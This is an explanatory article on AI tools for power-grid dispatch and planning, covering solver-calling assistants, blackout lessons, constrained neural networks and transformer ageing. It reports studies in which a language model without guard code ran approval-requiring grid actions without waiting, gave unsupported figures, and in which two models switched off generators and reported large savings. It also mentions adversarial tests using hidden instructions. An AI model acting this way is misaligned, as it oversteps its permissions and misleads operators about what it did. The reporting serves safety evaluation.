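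The 40 MW move passes every check, but it leaves line 1-2 exactly at its limit after the outage. Line ratings usually apply to active and reactive power combined. If the line also carried 40 Mvar of reactive power, its total loading would be √(200² + 40²), or 204 MVA, above a 200 MVA limit. A careful operator might move 50 MW instead, at extra cost.

N-1 security also covers the loss of a generator. If either generator trips here, the other has to supply all 300 MW, and the line flows stay within their emergency limits. But the calculation assumes that the remaining generator has the capacity and can raise its output in time. It does not show how far the frequency falls before that happens.

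### Language models that call a solver

Developers of grid assistants increasingly leave the arithmetic to a solver. The language model turns the operator's request into a solver call, the solver runs the power flow, and the model reports the result. For the proposal above, the model would send outputs of 210 MW and 90 MW to the solver, request an N-1 analysis and report the overload on line 1-2. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) of China Southern's research institute point out in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that instructing the model to obey circuit laws does not replace this numerical check.

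eGridGPT is an early design of this kind from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called NREL. In the eleven-step workflow that Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out in *eGridGPT*, the language model reads the operator's question alongside live data and drafts suggestions. A physics-based digital twin simulates them with current data before the operator sees any. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communications link, and have the twin run the options again. A further filter removes suggestions that might cause serious disruption, and the operator decides among the rest.

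The laboratory did not report a test of that workflow. Its one preliminary result was for a preparatory task, matching equipment names between the model used in live operation and the one used for planning. The two models often name the same equipment differently, and staff usually need several weeks to match the names. A language model produced matches within a minute. A planning case adjusted with those matches gave nearly the same flow on a major transmission path as the case from the live system. Matching names this way could help keep a digital twin accurate, but the result is not evidence that checks with the twin would catch bad suggestions.

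France's RTE has since published pypowsybl-mcp, working software that connects language models to a simulation library RTE itself uses. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes the software. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI to other programs, and has 34 tools for jobs such as loading a network, changing it, solving a power flow and running an N-1 analysis. In the intended workflow, one AI agent plans the study, a person approves the plan, and other agents carry it out.

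Picault and Goubet had to solve two problems that any such tool will face. First, servers built on the protocol usually treat each call as separate, but a grid study changes a network and then tests the changed version, so their server keeps the network in memory for the whole session. Second, an N-1 analysis of a real grid produces more results than a language model can usefully read, so the server filters or combines them first and keeps the details available on request. The filter needs as much scrutiny as the solver, because the operator may never see a breach that it drops. The server can also export the study as a script, which is more helpful for checking because an engineer can rerun it without the language model.

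In preliminary tests, the agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on full-size RTE grids. The full-size result is encouraging because most demonstrations use small networks. But Picault and Goubet give no success rate, and they have not yet run their planned benchmarks and user studies. The tests also do not cover live dispatch, because the software is for grid studies.

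The most thorough test so far comes from Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They connected language models to a model of the Greek transmission network with 35 nodes and 46 lines. The language model can only choose among nine approved tools and fill in their inputs. Ordinary code between the model and the tools enforces four rules:

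- Only approved tools run.
- No request exceeds a set number of steps.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from the solver, the database or the checked inputs.

The approval rule covers simulated line outages. Each approval applies to one tool with one set of inputs, can be used once and expires after five minutes by default. To enforce the rule on numbers, the code gives the language model each result as a labelled fact. The model writes the label in its answer, and the code fills in the value, unit and time. If the model types a figure itself, the code withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results instead.

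The researchers ran 118 tasks, including 14 adversarial ones that used tricks such as hidden instructions and corrupted measurements. All four rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. Over 590 runs with the main model, Mistral-Nemo, the system completed 93.7% of tasks. When the researchers removed the protective code, the same model ran all 45 requests that needed approval without waiting for it, and only 39% of its answers gave numbers that were supported by data. The protection therefore came from the code, which added at most 16 milliseconds to a request.

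These results are strong evidence about permissions and the origin of numbers, but weaker evidence about dispatch, because the tasks asked for data, simulations and forecasts and never for a remedial action. The digital twin is also crude. It divides the country's total load for the hour equally among 20 load points, so a large city may get the same demand as a small town. The solver then calculates line flows correctly, but for an unrealistic pattern of demand. The system handles failed calculations well. If the power flow has no solution, it reports the assessment as unavailable, whereas a careless design might report zero breaches.

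### Wrong measurements and the August 2003 blackout

A proposed action passes the check if one model of the grid, starting from one estimate of its state, stays within its limits for each outage on a list. Two major blackouts illustrate how much such a check can miss. AI caused neither, but a check on an AI's proposal would have the same weaknesses.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, according to the official investigation's *Interim Report* (2003). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), identifies the most important causes as computer failures at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, which left its operators unaware of what was happening, and power lines that touched trees. It also reports that MISO, the organisation responsible for monitoring reliability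 across the region, had no working state estimation or contingency analysis for most of the afternoon.

At 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution that fit the measurements poorly. A 230 kV line was out of service, but the estimator still treated it as in service because MISO had not yet set up an automatic link to the line's status. An analyst corrected the status and got a good solution at 13:00. The analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes in order to find the problem, and went to lunch without turning it back on.

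MISO staff noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then a 345 kV line in southern Ohio had tripped, and its status wasn't automatically linked to the estimator either, so the estimator failed again. A MISO operator mistakenly said that the line was in service, and an engineer kept trying to solve the wrong network until a phone call to PJM, the neighbouring grid operator, established that the line was out. MISO's tools were fully back at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

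The Eastlake 5 generating unit tripped at 13:31, and the loss of FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line at 15:05 left the utility's grid without N-1 security. FirstEnergy ran no contingency analysis after either event, and MISO could not warn it. An AI tool that checked a proposal at 14:30 against MISO's last good estimate would have tested it on a grid with Eastlake 5 still running and the 345 kV line still closed.

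Suppose the model of the three-node grid has line 1-2 closed when it is actually open. The check on the 40 MW move gives a flow of 167 MW on line 1-3, but the true flow is 200 MW, well above the normal limit. If line 1-3 then trips, the generator at node 1 is disconnected and the grid loses 200 MW. A working meter on line 1-3 would reveal the mismatch, so the first step of the check should include how well the estimate fits the measurements.

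Grid measurements can contradict each other without showing which one is wrong. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a line shows a flow of 58 MW while the circuit breakers connecting it read open. Either the flow or the breaker status is wrong, and the software needs other measurements to determine which. State estimation has improved a great deal since 2003, and transmission control rooms now get a solution in around 99.9% of cases, typically within 60 seconds. But a solution can still rest on a wrong switch position, so the checking software should not pass a proposed action when the estimate is too old or fits the measurements badly.

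### Voltage, stability and the April 2025 blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. A 49-member panel led by experts from two unaffected grid companies carried out the official investigation, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies. The panel found no single cause and described the event as the first overvoltage blackout on the European grid.

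*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the report's conclusions, describes how the blackout unfolded. Many generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada producing 355 MW disconnected, and the voltage rose. Another 1,655 MW disconnected within the next 20 seconds, and the voltage rose further. By 12:33:21, the Iberian Peninsula had lost its AC connections to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

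A DC power flow would not have shown this, because it holds every voltage at its nominal value. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French grid companies had taken agreed measures against oscillations, which are swings of power between distant parts of the grid. The measures damped the swings but also reduced the loading of transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. A DC check would show the lower line flows but not the higher voltages, so it can make a harmful action look like an improvement.

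An AC power flow calculates voltages, but whether a proposed action passes the check depends on the voltage limits and on how the model represents generators. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A calculated voltage of 434 kV would therefore pass, even though some generators could disconnect if it rose by 1 kV. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants also kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not adjust it in response to voltage. A model that assumed they did would have overstated how well the plants could control voltage.

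N-1 analysis removes one element at a time, but in Spain one disconnection led to others within seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says voltage and frequency were within acceptable limits until 12:03 and that later events went far beyond the N-1 criterion.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is less favourable to the operator. The US research institute found that voltages at many points rose above the normal range into the emergency range during the morning. Both accounts warrant some caution, because Red Eléctrica was describing its own performance, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work.

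EPRI also points out that fast switching can outpace contingency tools, which typically run every five or ten minutes or after a trigger. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. An AI tool that produces plans in seconds would make this problem worse unless each new plan starts from an estimate of the grid's state that includes the effects of the last one. EPRI notes that the reports do not document which contingency tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

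Even a perfect AC power flow describes only a steady state. Meng and colleagues stress that it cannot establish dynamic stability, the grid's ability to settle into an acceptable state after a disturbance. After a line trips, generators may swing so far apart that they lose synchronism before reaching the state that the power flow describes. Checking for this requires a simulation of the generators and their controls in the seconds after a fault. Proposals that change flows across a weak connection, or switch off generators that support voltage, need that simulation as well as a power flow.

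### Missing outages and wrong questions

A solver can only assess the outages it is given. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, gave four language models access to a solver and a synthetic 200-node grid. They asked each model to find the most critical single-line outages, ranked by cost, voltage breaches or infeasibility, meaning that no permitted dispatch could meet demand within the limits. All four found the outage that raised costs most, by 21.6%, but all four missed an outage that made the problem infeasible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also missed a second infeasible outage, which the other three reported.

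Konjicija and Peleš think the models probably did not search far enough down a list of lines ranked by loading. They also blame the wording of the request, which named cost before infeasibility, although a potential blackout matters far more than an expensive redispatch. Better instructions might help, but it is safer not to let the language model choose which outages to test. A plain power flow took about 0.02 seconds on this grid, so testing a proposal against the loss of each of the grid's 246 lines and transformers would take about five seconds, less than a single call to the language model.

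A person still needs to be responsible for the contingency list. It should include single events that disconnect several elements, such as the failure of a tower carrying two lines or of a substation through which several solar farms connect. Planned outages and recent switching can also make combinations of failures dangerous that were harmless when engineers wrote the list.

In another experiment, the researchers asked four models to cut generation costs by adjusting the output of generators on a grid that already had the cheapest dispatch. Two models reported that they could find no saving. The other two, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switched generators off and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. The solver's calculations were correct, but the models had changed the problem and removed generating capacity that an operator might have been keeping in reserve.

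Smaller misreadings are harder to spot. In the Greek study by Mylonas and colleagues, the main model chose the wrong tool or inputs in 11 of 310 ordinary runs. Five times it fetched similar but wrong data, such as a solar forecast when the request was for wind. Three times it ran the power flow for a neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers came from the database or solver, so the rule on numbers did not prevent these errors.

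To guard against such errors, a system should show each result with the inputs that produced it. The Greek system prints the variable, the time and the tool's inputs with each result, so an operator who asked about 18:00 can see if the figures are for 17:00. A dispatch check should also list the changes it applied, the age of the state estimate, the limits it used and the outages it tested. A written rationale from the language model cannot replace these facts about the calculation. Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators notice a wrong source under time pressure, but they plan to do so in a simulated control room.

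## Building physical limits and operators' rules into the dispatch model

A power-flow check can stop an unsafe proposal, but the operator then needs a new one while the line keeps heating. In the earlier example of a 20-minute overload, one rejected plan left only nine minutes for a second plan. Designers therefore build the grid's limits and the operators' rules into the model so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. This also makes the search more efficient, because the model tries fewer actions during training that the grid could never carry out.

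Much of this work concerns optimal power flow, the task of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. Conventional solvers can do this, but their speed varies. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a solver took 24 seconds on a Texas test grid at normal load and 83 seconds after the load rose by less than 10%. A neural network trained on solved cases produces a solution in milliseconds, but ordinary training does not enforce the grid's limits.

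A soft constraint only penalises a breach of a limit, while a hard constraint excludes every output that breaks one.

### A penalty during training

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how far its predictions are from the solved cases. In a physics-informed model, the loss also includes a penalty for breaking physical limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use this form for a quantity c, such as a voltage or a generator's output:

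loss = prediction error + λ × average of [max(0, c − c_max)² + max(0, c_min − c)²]

The penalty is zero within the limits and grows with the square of the breach. The weight λ sets how much a breach matters compared with an inaccurate prediction.

In the three-node example, N-1 security requires generator 1 to produce no more than 200 MW. Suppose its power is 20 euros per MWh cheaper than generator 2's, and the penalty for exceeding the limit by v MW is 5v². Over an hour, the breach changes the total by

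5v² − 20v

This is lowest at v = 2, so the best dispatch by this measure is 202 MW and 98 MW, which breaks the limit by 2 MW. A penalty ten times as large reduces the breach to 0.2 MW, but increasing a squared penalty never removes the breach completely, because the penalty is almost flat near the limit. A penalty of 25 euros for each MW over the limit would remove it, since every extra megawatt would then cost more than it saves.

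Bhan and colleagues use a logarithmic penalty, ρ log(1 + v), which also rises steeply from zero. They prove that if ρ is above a certain threshold, the true optimum remains a local optimum of the penalised problem. The threshold depends on conditions at the optimum, which operators do not know in advance. Because the guarantee is only local, a larger breach can still lower the total cost. With ρ = 25 in the example, the penalty for a very small breach exceeds the saving, but a 1 MW breach saves 20 euros and incurs a penalty of only 17.

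A penalty for breaking limits acts only during training, so it adds no computation once the model is in service, but it also cannot guarantee that the model will stay within those limits. A network trained with a well-chosen penalty can still break a limit when given a case unlike those it was trained on.

### Moving the proposal to the nearest permitted one

A projection layer is a final step that replaces the network's raw output y with the closest permitted dispatch g:

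minimise ‖g − y‖² for g within the limits

The AI tool in the three-node example proposed 210 MW and 90 MW. The outputs must add up to 300 MW, and neither may exceed 200 MW, because losing line 1-3 restricts generator 1 and losing line 2-3 restricts generator 2 in the same way. The closest permitted dispatch is 200 MW and 100 MW. It is also the cheapest secure dispatch in this example, but in other cases the closest permitted dispatch can cost more than the optimum.

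A simple algorithm can enforce generator limits and total balance. The one in *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) cuts each output back to its limit, shares the missing power among the generators in proportion to their ranges, and repeats this up to 15 times. In the example, it first cuts generator 1 from 210 to 200 MW, which leaves 10 MW missing. It then gives each generator 5 MW and cuts generator 1 back again, which leaves 5 MW missing. The shortfall keeps halving, and after 11 rounds it is below the algorithm's tolerance of 0.005 MW. The algorithm doesn't include line limits. It works here only because the line limit translates into a limit on one generator, which is rarely so simple in a large network.

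Another method starts from a dispatch already known to be safe. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) draws a straight line from that safe point s to the network's output y and looks for the furthest permitted point along it:

g = s + κ(y − s), with κ between 0 and 1

The software tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats. From a safe point of 150 MW each, κ = 0.5 gives 180 and 120, which passes. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives 195 and 105, which also passes, but 0.875 gives 202.5 and 97.5, which fails. The search approaches 200 and 100 from the safe side, so stopping early still gives a permitted dispatch. Finding a safe point quickly is difficult when the full power-flow equations apply. The method does this by replacing the permitted set with a simpler region inside it, which excludes some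 permitted dispatches.

In DC3, a method for the full AC problem, the network predicts only some of the quantities. A power-flow solver computes the rest, and a series of small corrections then brings the result within equipment limits. Donti reports in *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems* that DC3 met every constraint on a 57-node grid in 0.089 seconds, against 0.949 seconds for a conventional solver, at almost the same cost. An ordinary neural network in the same test violated the power-flow equations. Donti also describes a controller with a projection layer that keeps a system stable even if the network in front of it has random weights. The guarantee comes entirely from the layer, so stability is not evidence that the network has learned anything useful.

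The operator should see the raw proposal as well as the corrected one. A 10 MW correction is routine, but one of 300 MW suggests that the network cannot handle the situation, even if the final dispatch looks normal.

Projection also takes computing time, because most grid constraints need many rounds of correction. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reduces the work by dropping constraints that are unlikely to matter in a given case. With 100 rounds of correction, it kept an average of 21.5 of 372 line-flow constraints. Under certain assumptions, the remaining breaches still shrink exponentially with each round.

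### Proving how bad the worst breach can be

Formal verification leaves the network as it is and calculates the largest breach it could produce for any input in a stated range X:

worst breach = max over x in X of max(0, c(x) − c_max, c_min − c(x))

Suppose a tiny network sets generator 1's output from the load D at node 3:

G₁ = 0.6D + 0.5 max(0, D − 280)

For loads from 180 to 300 MW, the network's highest output is 190 MW, so it provably stays within the 200 MW limit. At a load of 310 MW, which the proof does not cover, the network outputs 201 MW and exceeds the limit.

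Real networks contain hundreds of these max terms. An exact method gives each one a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Giraud and colleagues therefore use a faster tool, which encloses the network's output between simple upper and lower bounds. If the upper bound stays below the limit, the limit holds. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the check on each. To find the worst breach, the researchers repeatedly test whether it could exceed a given size, halving the range of possible sizes each time. If the tool runs out of time, the breach it reports may be larger than the true worst breach, but never smaller.

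They tested grids of 57 to 793 nodes, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The certified worst-case breaches were larger than any in the 5,000 test cases for each grid. Loose bounds may explain part of that gap, but tests can also miss the worst cases, so passing every test is weaker evidence than a proof. The researchers then added the worst-case bound to the training loss. For networks that predict generator settings, this cut the certified breaches of active-power limits by at least 55%.

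The 2025 study describes this as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for large networks of this kind. Verification here means that the researchers calculated an upper bound on the size of every type of breach, and some of the bounds are high. For generator voltages, the bound was zero on the 118-node grid but reached 10% of nominal voltage on some other grids. A breach of that size on a 400 kV line would exceed the limit by 40 kV.

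Verifying all the limits also requires giving up some accuracy. If a neural network predicts generator settings, a power-flow solver must calculate the other voltages and line flows, and the verification tool can't analyze the solver's iterations. Predicting every voltage directly makes all the limits verifiable, but the power implied by those voltages doesn't exactly match demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a system-wide mismatch of up to 1%, which would be about 132 MW on their largest grid.

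### Short action lists and trigger rules for switching

Switching is hard to optimise because the choices are discrete. In the simulator RTE built for its competitions, each substation has two busbars (the conductors that lines and generators connect to), and an action assigns each connection to one or the other. A substation with ten connections has 512 distinct arrangements. Switching is still attractive because it uses circuit breakers that grid companies already own. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026), these breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations.

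On a 118-node grid, the simulator offers 72,957 substation actions. Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024), in *HUGO*, cut these to 2,030. They took 2,000 from the winner of the 2022 competition and added 30 that experts at RTE had chosen. Their reinforcement learning agent also follows fixed rules based on the loading of the most heavily loaded line:

- **Above 95%:** the learned model ranks the actions, and the simulator tries them in that order until one brings the loading below 95%.
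- **From 85% to 95%:** the agent searches 500 arrangements of the whole grid that have proved stable in earlier simulations.
- **Below 80%:** the agent returns substations to their normal arrangement if this does not make the grid less stable.
- **Otherwise:** it does nothing, apart from reconnecting lines that have tripped.

The agent scored 41.3 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and surviving every scenario scores 80. An earlier version without the 500 arrangements scored 37.1. A version that simply started acting at 85% scored 33.1, so early intervention helped only when the agent had good arrangements to aim for. The best agent typically survived only 17 of the 52 week-long scenarios, far too few for unsupervised use.

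Later work also supports combining learning with rules. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested agents that look ahead through possible sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. They found that reinforcement learning alone was not enough and that the agents also needed a small set of expert rules, a simple pass-or-fail reward and a view of the grid that showed only line loadings.

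Operators' preferences can also go into the reward. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, reward spare line capacity and penalise both frequent switching and departures from the grid's normal arrangement. They vary the weights to produce several agents from which an operator can choose. These agents were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure after line outages than one trained on a single aim. But the researchers tested them on a five-node grid in only two scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in a real control room.

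An action on the short list of approved actions may still be unsafe, because the same action can be safe in one grid state and unsafe in another. In the three-node grid, moving 40 MW restores N-1 security when generator 1 produces 240 MW, but not when it produces 250 MW. Lehna's agent therefore simulates each action before taking it.

### Imitating an expert

A model can learn to copy an expert instead of learning by trial and error. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) used two rule-based programs as experts on a 14-node grid. Both act only when a line reaches 97% of its limit. The simpler one then simulates every action and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum loading. The N-1 expert also simulates line outages after each action, which makes it safer but much slower.

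De Jong and colleagues trained a neural network on about 196,000 expert decisions. It chose the expert's action in 76% of test cases. Many of its errors occurred where the expert had chosen different actions in nearly identical situations. The researchers suspect that the experts' simulations used load and generation forecasts that the network did not receive. Records of human decisions would have the same problem, since a log rarely includes the phone call that led an operator to choose one action over another.

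The network ran the grid better than its accuracy suggests, especially in combination with simulation.

| Who chooses the action | Days completed, all lines available | Days completed, unplanned outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.39% | 4.7 s |
| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with each action simulated first | 98.95% | 89.62% | 0.011 s |
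| Same, with the N-1 expert taking over at high loading | 99.97% | 95.17% | 0.093 s |

During an outage, the simpler expert replaced the N-1 expert. The combination in the last row was about 50 times faster than the N-1 expert and did better when lines failed unexpectedly, which is surprising for a model that learned by copying. The researchers suggest that the network's bias towards common actions helped, because actions that work in many situations are likely to be robust.

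De Jong's work is part of AI4REALNET. CORDIS reports that a later imitation agent from the project outperformed reinforcement learning. The agent learned from "soft labels", which spread credit over several good actions instead of marking one as correct. Imitation also helps human control, because engineers know which expert the model should resemble and can investigate when it behaves differently. But small departures from the expert can add up until the model reaches states the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow.

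### A line-fault assistant that weighs physical evidence

After a line trips, the operator has to identify the fault, find the right procedure and decide whether to try re-energising the line. In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model-Based Intelligent Auxiliary Decision-Making*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 assistant for these tasks from State Grid's East China branch, Xi'an Jiaotong University and a technology company. It searches a library of procedures and past cases and gives the best matches to a language model, which drafts the advice.

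An ordinary text search can confuse faults that sound alike. A short circuit between two phases and a fault from one phase to ground may have similar descriptions, but only the ground fault produces a large zero-sequence current, the part common to all three phases. The assistant therefore scores each document on four measures:

S = 0.30 S_text + 0.25 S_features + 0.30 S_physics + 0.15 S_metadata

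The first two compare the wording and the electrical measurements. The last checks that the document applies to the right voltage, equipment and version of the rules. The physics term is

S_physics = exp(−η₁r − η₂d − η₃b)

r is the mismatch between the measurements and the power-flow equations, d is the distance from the typical pattern for the document's fault type, and b is the mismatch with the electrical conditions that such a fault would impose. The η values are weights. A document with a text score of 0.9 and a physics score of 0.1 gets 0.30 from those two terms. One with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.48, so it ranks higher if the other terms are equal.

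This is a soft constraint, since a document with a physics score of zero can still reach 0.70. Zhou and colleagues chose it so that the search would not discard important non-electrical information, such as a failed communications link. The score applies only to the evidence, not to what the recommended action would do to the grid, so the operator still needs a power-flow check.

The assistant calculates its confidence from the best document's score and lowers it when many documents score about the same or when they contradict each other. If confidence is too low or the conflict too great, it gives no firm recommendation and alerts the operator that the evidence needs human review. It also gives less weight to old cases and updates its index when procedures or protection settings change.

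Experienced dispatchers graded the assistant on 70 questions about faults. It diagnosed 94.3% correctly. Its hallucination rate, which counts statements that lacked evidence or contradicted physics or procedure, was 2.9%. A general language model diagnosed 71.4% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 21.4%. Without the physics term, the assistant's accuracy fell to 88.6%, or four fewer correct diagnoses. Without the confidence control, its hallucination rate rose to 10%.

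The test shows that the assistant clearly outperforms a general model on questions of this kind, but not how accurate it would be in service. The researchers constructed the 70 questions instead of randomly sampling real faults. Even with a random sample, the same result would mean the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often the assistant referred a case to a person, so it is unclear how much work it would leave for the operator.

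The researchers wrote 48 further questions using a standard 39-node grid, with several fault types and loads from 80% to 120% of normal. They say the assistant did better than the alternatives but give no figures, so the 94.3% does not apply to that grid. They also tested the assistant on one real fault from February 2024, when ice caused a flashover on a 500 kV mountain line. The assistant identified the cause and advised against re-energising the line before an inspection. It took 10 to 20 seconds, compared with 5 to 15 minutes for a dispatcher searching the documents.

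### Outdated limits and excluded actions

A built-in limit is only as accurate as the engineers' description of the grid. The 200 MW cap on generator 1 comes from the emergency limit of line 1-2. If hot weather lowers that limit to 180 MW, the projection layer will still allow 200 MW, and losing line 1-3 would then overload line 1-2 by 20 MW. If the company instead upgrades the line to 220 MW, the layer will keep cutting safe proposals back to 200 MW, which wastes 400 euros an hour. If the screen shows only the corrected dispatch, the operator may never notice this waste.

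Limits should enter the model as live data wherever possible, and the model should not run if they are out of date. Changes to the grid's connections are harder to accommodate. Bhan and colleagues note that most neural networks for optimal power flow need retraining when an outage alters those connections. *Review of Hybrid Data-driven and Physics-based Modeling* (Ruan, He and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2024) warns that a wrong physical assumption can seriously reduce accuracy. The same danger applies to physics-informed models of transformer ageing.

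Expert rules can exclude good actions as well as bad ones. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) points out that shortening the list of actions makes the search manageable but biases it. In Lehna's results, for example, the agent that aimed for whole-grid arrangements survived scenarios that earlier agents could not, using the same 2,030 actions in new combinations. In De Jong's results, however, a preference for familiar actions seemed to help. A sensible compromise is to keep the short list for live use and search the full set offline. Engineers can then review any promising new action and add it to the list if it passes.

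No method can enforce a limit that the designers left out. Lautenbacher's reward for spare line capacity has no voltage term, although lightly loaded lines pushed voltage up before the Spanish blackout. An agent could earn a high reward while making overvoltage worse.

### How far the methods scale

Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that most tests of models combining data and physics were small. That remains true of much of the work on switching and imitation, but tests on optimal power flow are now much larger. Bhan and colleagues trained one network on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 nodes. On new operating conditions for those grids, its generation costs were within 2.45% of the optimum on average. They then adapted it to two new grids, a 6,470-node model of the French grid and a synthetic 10,000-node grid. Adapting it to each grid took 100 solved examples and less than 80 minutes on one graphics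 processor.

The network's raw output was still not guaranteed to be a permitted dispatch. One reason is that the permitted dispatches can form separate regions. As demand changes, the best dispatch may jump from one region to another, while the network's output changes smoothly and passes through forbidden dispatches. Bhan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first uses the output as the starting point for a conventional solver, which cut the number of solver steps on the Texas grid by a factor of about 7.5. The second uses a projection to move the output to a nearby permitted dispatch. On the 10,000-node grid, this gave dispatches that met all the modelled limits and cost 0.57% more than the optimum. The researchers prove that the projection finds a unique answer if the network's output is close enough to the optimum, and it succeeded in all their tests of adapted models.

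These limits apply to the grid as it is currently connected and do not account for the loss of another line. In the three-node example, such a projection would leave the AI's proposal of 210 MW and 90 MW unchanged, so the operator would still need contingency analysis to reject it.

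## Estimating transformer ageing with heat equations and measured data

The limits in a dispatch model include transformer load ratings, which are proxies for temperature limits. Heat in the winding damages a transformer, so it can safely carry more than its rated load on a cold night but less in a heatwave. Engineers who can estimate this heat well can offer operators extra capacity when it is safe, and can estimate how much of the insulation's life each hot day uses.

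### How load and weather heat the winding

A transformer produces heat in its iron core whenever it is energised, and in its windings in proportion to the square of the load. Ramirez, Pino and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-based Attention Physics-informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Ageing Assessment of Transformers*, studied a 1,100 kVA transformer at the Sierra Brava floating solar plant in Spain. Its core loses 842 W, and its windings lose another 9,800 W at full load. At 120% of full load the windings would lose 14,112 W, raising the total heat the oil must carry away by about 41%.

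The oil carries this heat to the tank walls and radiators, where it passes to the air. If the air is 10 °C warmer, the oil ends up roughly 10 °C warmer at the same load. The oil temperature changes slowly, so a transformer can often carry a short overload after a cool night. At Sierra Brava, the oil takes about four and a half hours to complete 63% of a temperature change.

Few transformers have temperature sensors inside the winding. Engineers usually measure the oil at the top of the tank and add the extra temperature of the winding. Once the load has been steady for some hours, the hot-spot temperature is

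T_hot = T_oil + ΔT_rated × K^y

Here K is the load as a fraction of the rated load, ΔT_rated is the extra temperature at full load (15.1 °C at Sierra Brava) and y is a constant for the type of transformer. After a sudden change in load, the standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) combines a fast term and a slow one. For a jump from no load to full load at Sierra Brava, with t in minutes, it gives

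T_hot − T_oil = 35.0(1 − e^(−t/20)) − 19.9(1 − e^(−t/130))

The winding heats up quickly, but the oil that cools it takes longer to speed up. The temperature difference between them peaks at about 26 °C after nearly an hour, then falls towards 15.1 °C. An engineer who used only the steady formula would underestimate the hot spot by 11 °C at the peak.

### How the hot spot ages the paper

Manufacturers treat some insulating paper to resist heat, and engineers call it thermally upgraded. For this paper, the US loading guide IEEE C57.91 gives the rate of ageing relative to the rate at 110 °C:

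F = exp(15000/383 − 15000/(T + 273))

T is the hot-spot temperature in degrees Celsius. F is 1.0 at 110 °C and about 2.7 at 120 °C, so four hours at 120 °C use about 11 hours of life.

Small temperature errors therefore cause large errors in estimated ageing. If a sensor reads 110 °C when the true temperature is 116 °C, the paper ages about 1.8 times as fast as assumed. The guide's usual benchmark for a normal life is 180,000 hours at 110 °C, or about 20 years. A transformer that always ran at a true 116 °C would reach the end of that life in about 11 years, when its records would still show about nine years left.

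The ageing formula also has to match the type of insulating paper. For ordinary paper, the IEC assumes a life of 30 years at 98 °C and doubles the rate of ageing for every 6 °C above that, which gives seven and a half years at 110 °C. A wrong paper type in the equipment database can therefore do more harm than a bad sensor.

To estimate remaining life, engineers add up F over the transformer's history, subtract the total from 180,000 hours and divide by the average rate they expect in future. If a transformer has used 100,000 hours and will age at half the normal rate, the remaining 80,000 hours will last about 18 years. The transformer may fail earlier or later than this, because one with brittle paper may run for years until the forces from a nearby short circuit break the insulation, and one with sound paper can fail for other reasons.

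### What a physics-informed neural network adds

The standard equations give a single hot-spot temperature, although the hottest point moves around the winding. They also depend on constants from a factory test. At Sierra Brava, the IEC equations slightly underestimated the hot-spot temperature while the solar panels were producing and overestimated it at night.

One remedy is to keep the equations and train a model to correct their errors. Aizpurua's two-part tutorial, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Transformer Condition Monitoring* (2025), describes earlier work of this kind. The second part explains how to include the heat equation in the training of a neural network.

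The network's inputs are a height x in the tank and a time t, and its main output is the oil temperature T at that point. Training compares T with the oil sensor's readings at the top of the tank and with the air temperature at the bottom, where the researchers assume the oil is as warm as the air.

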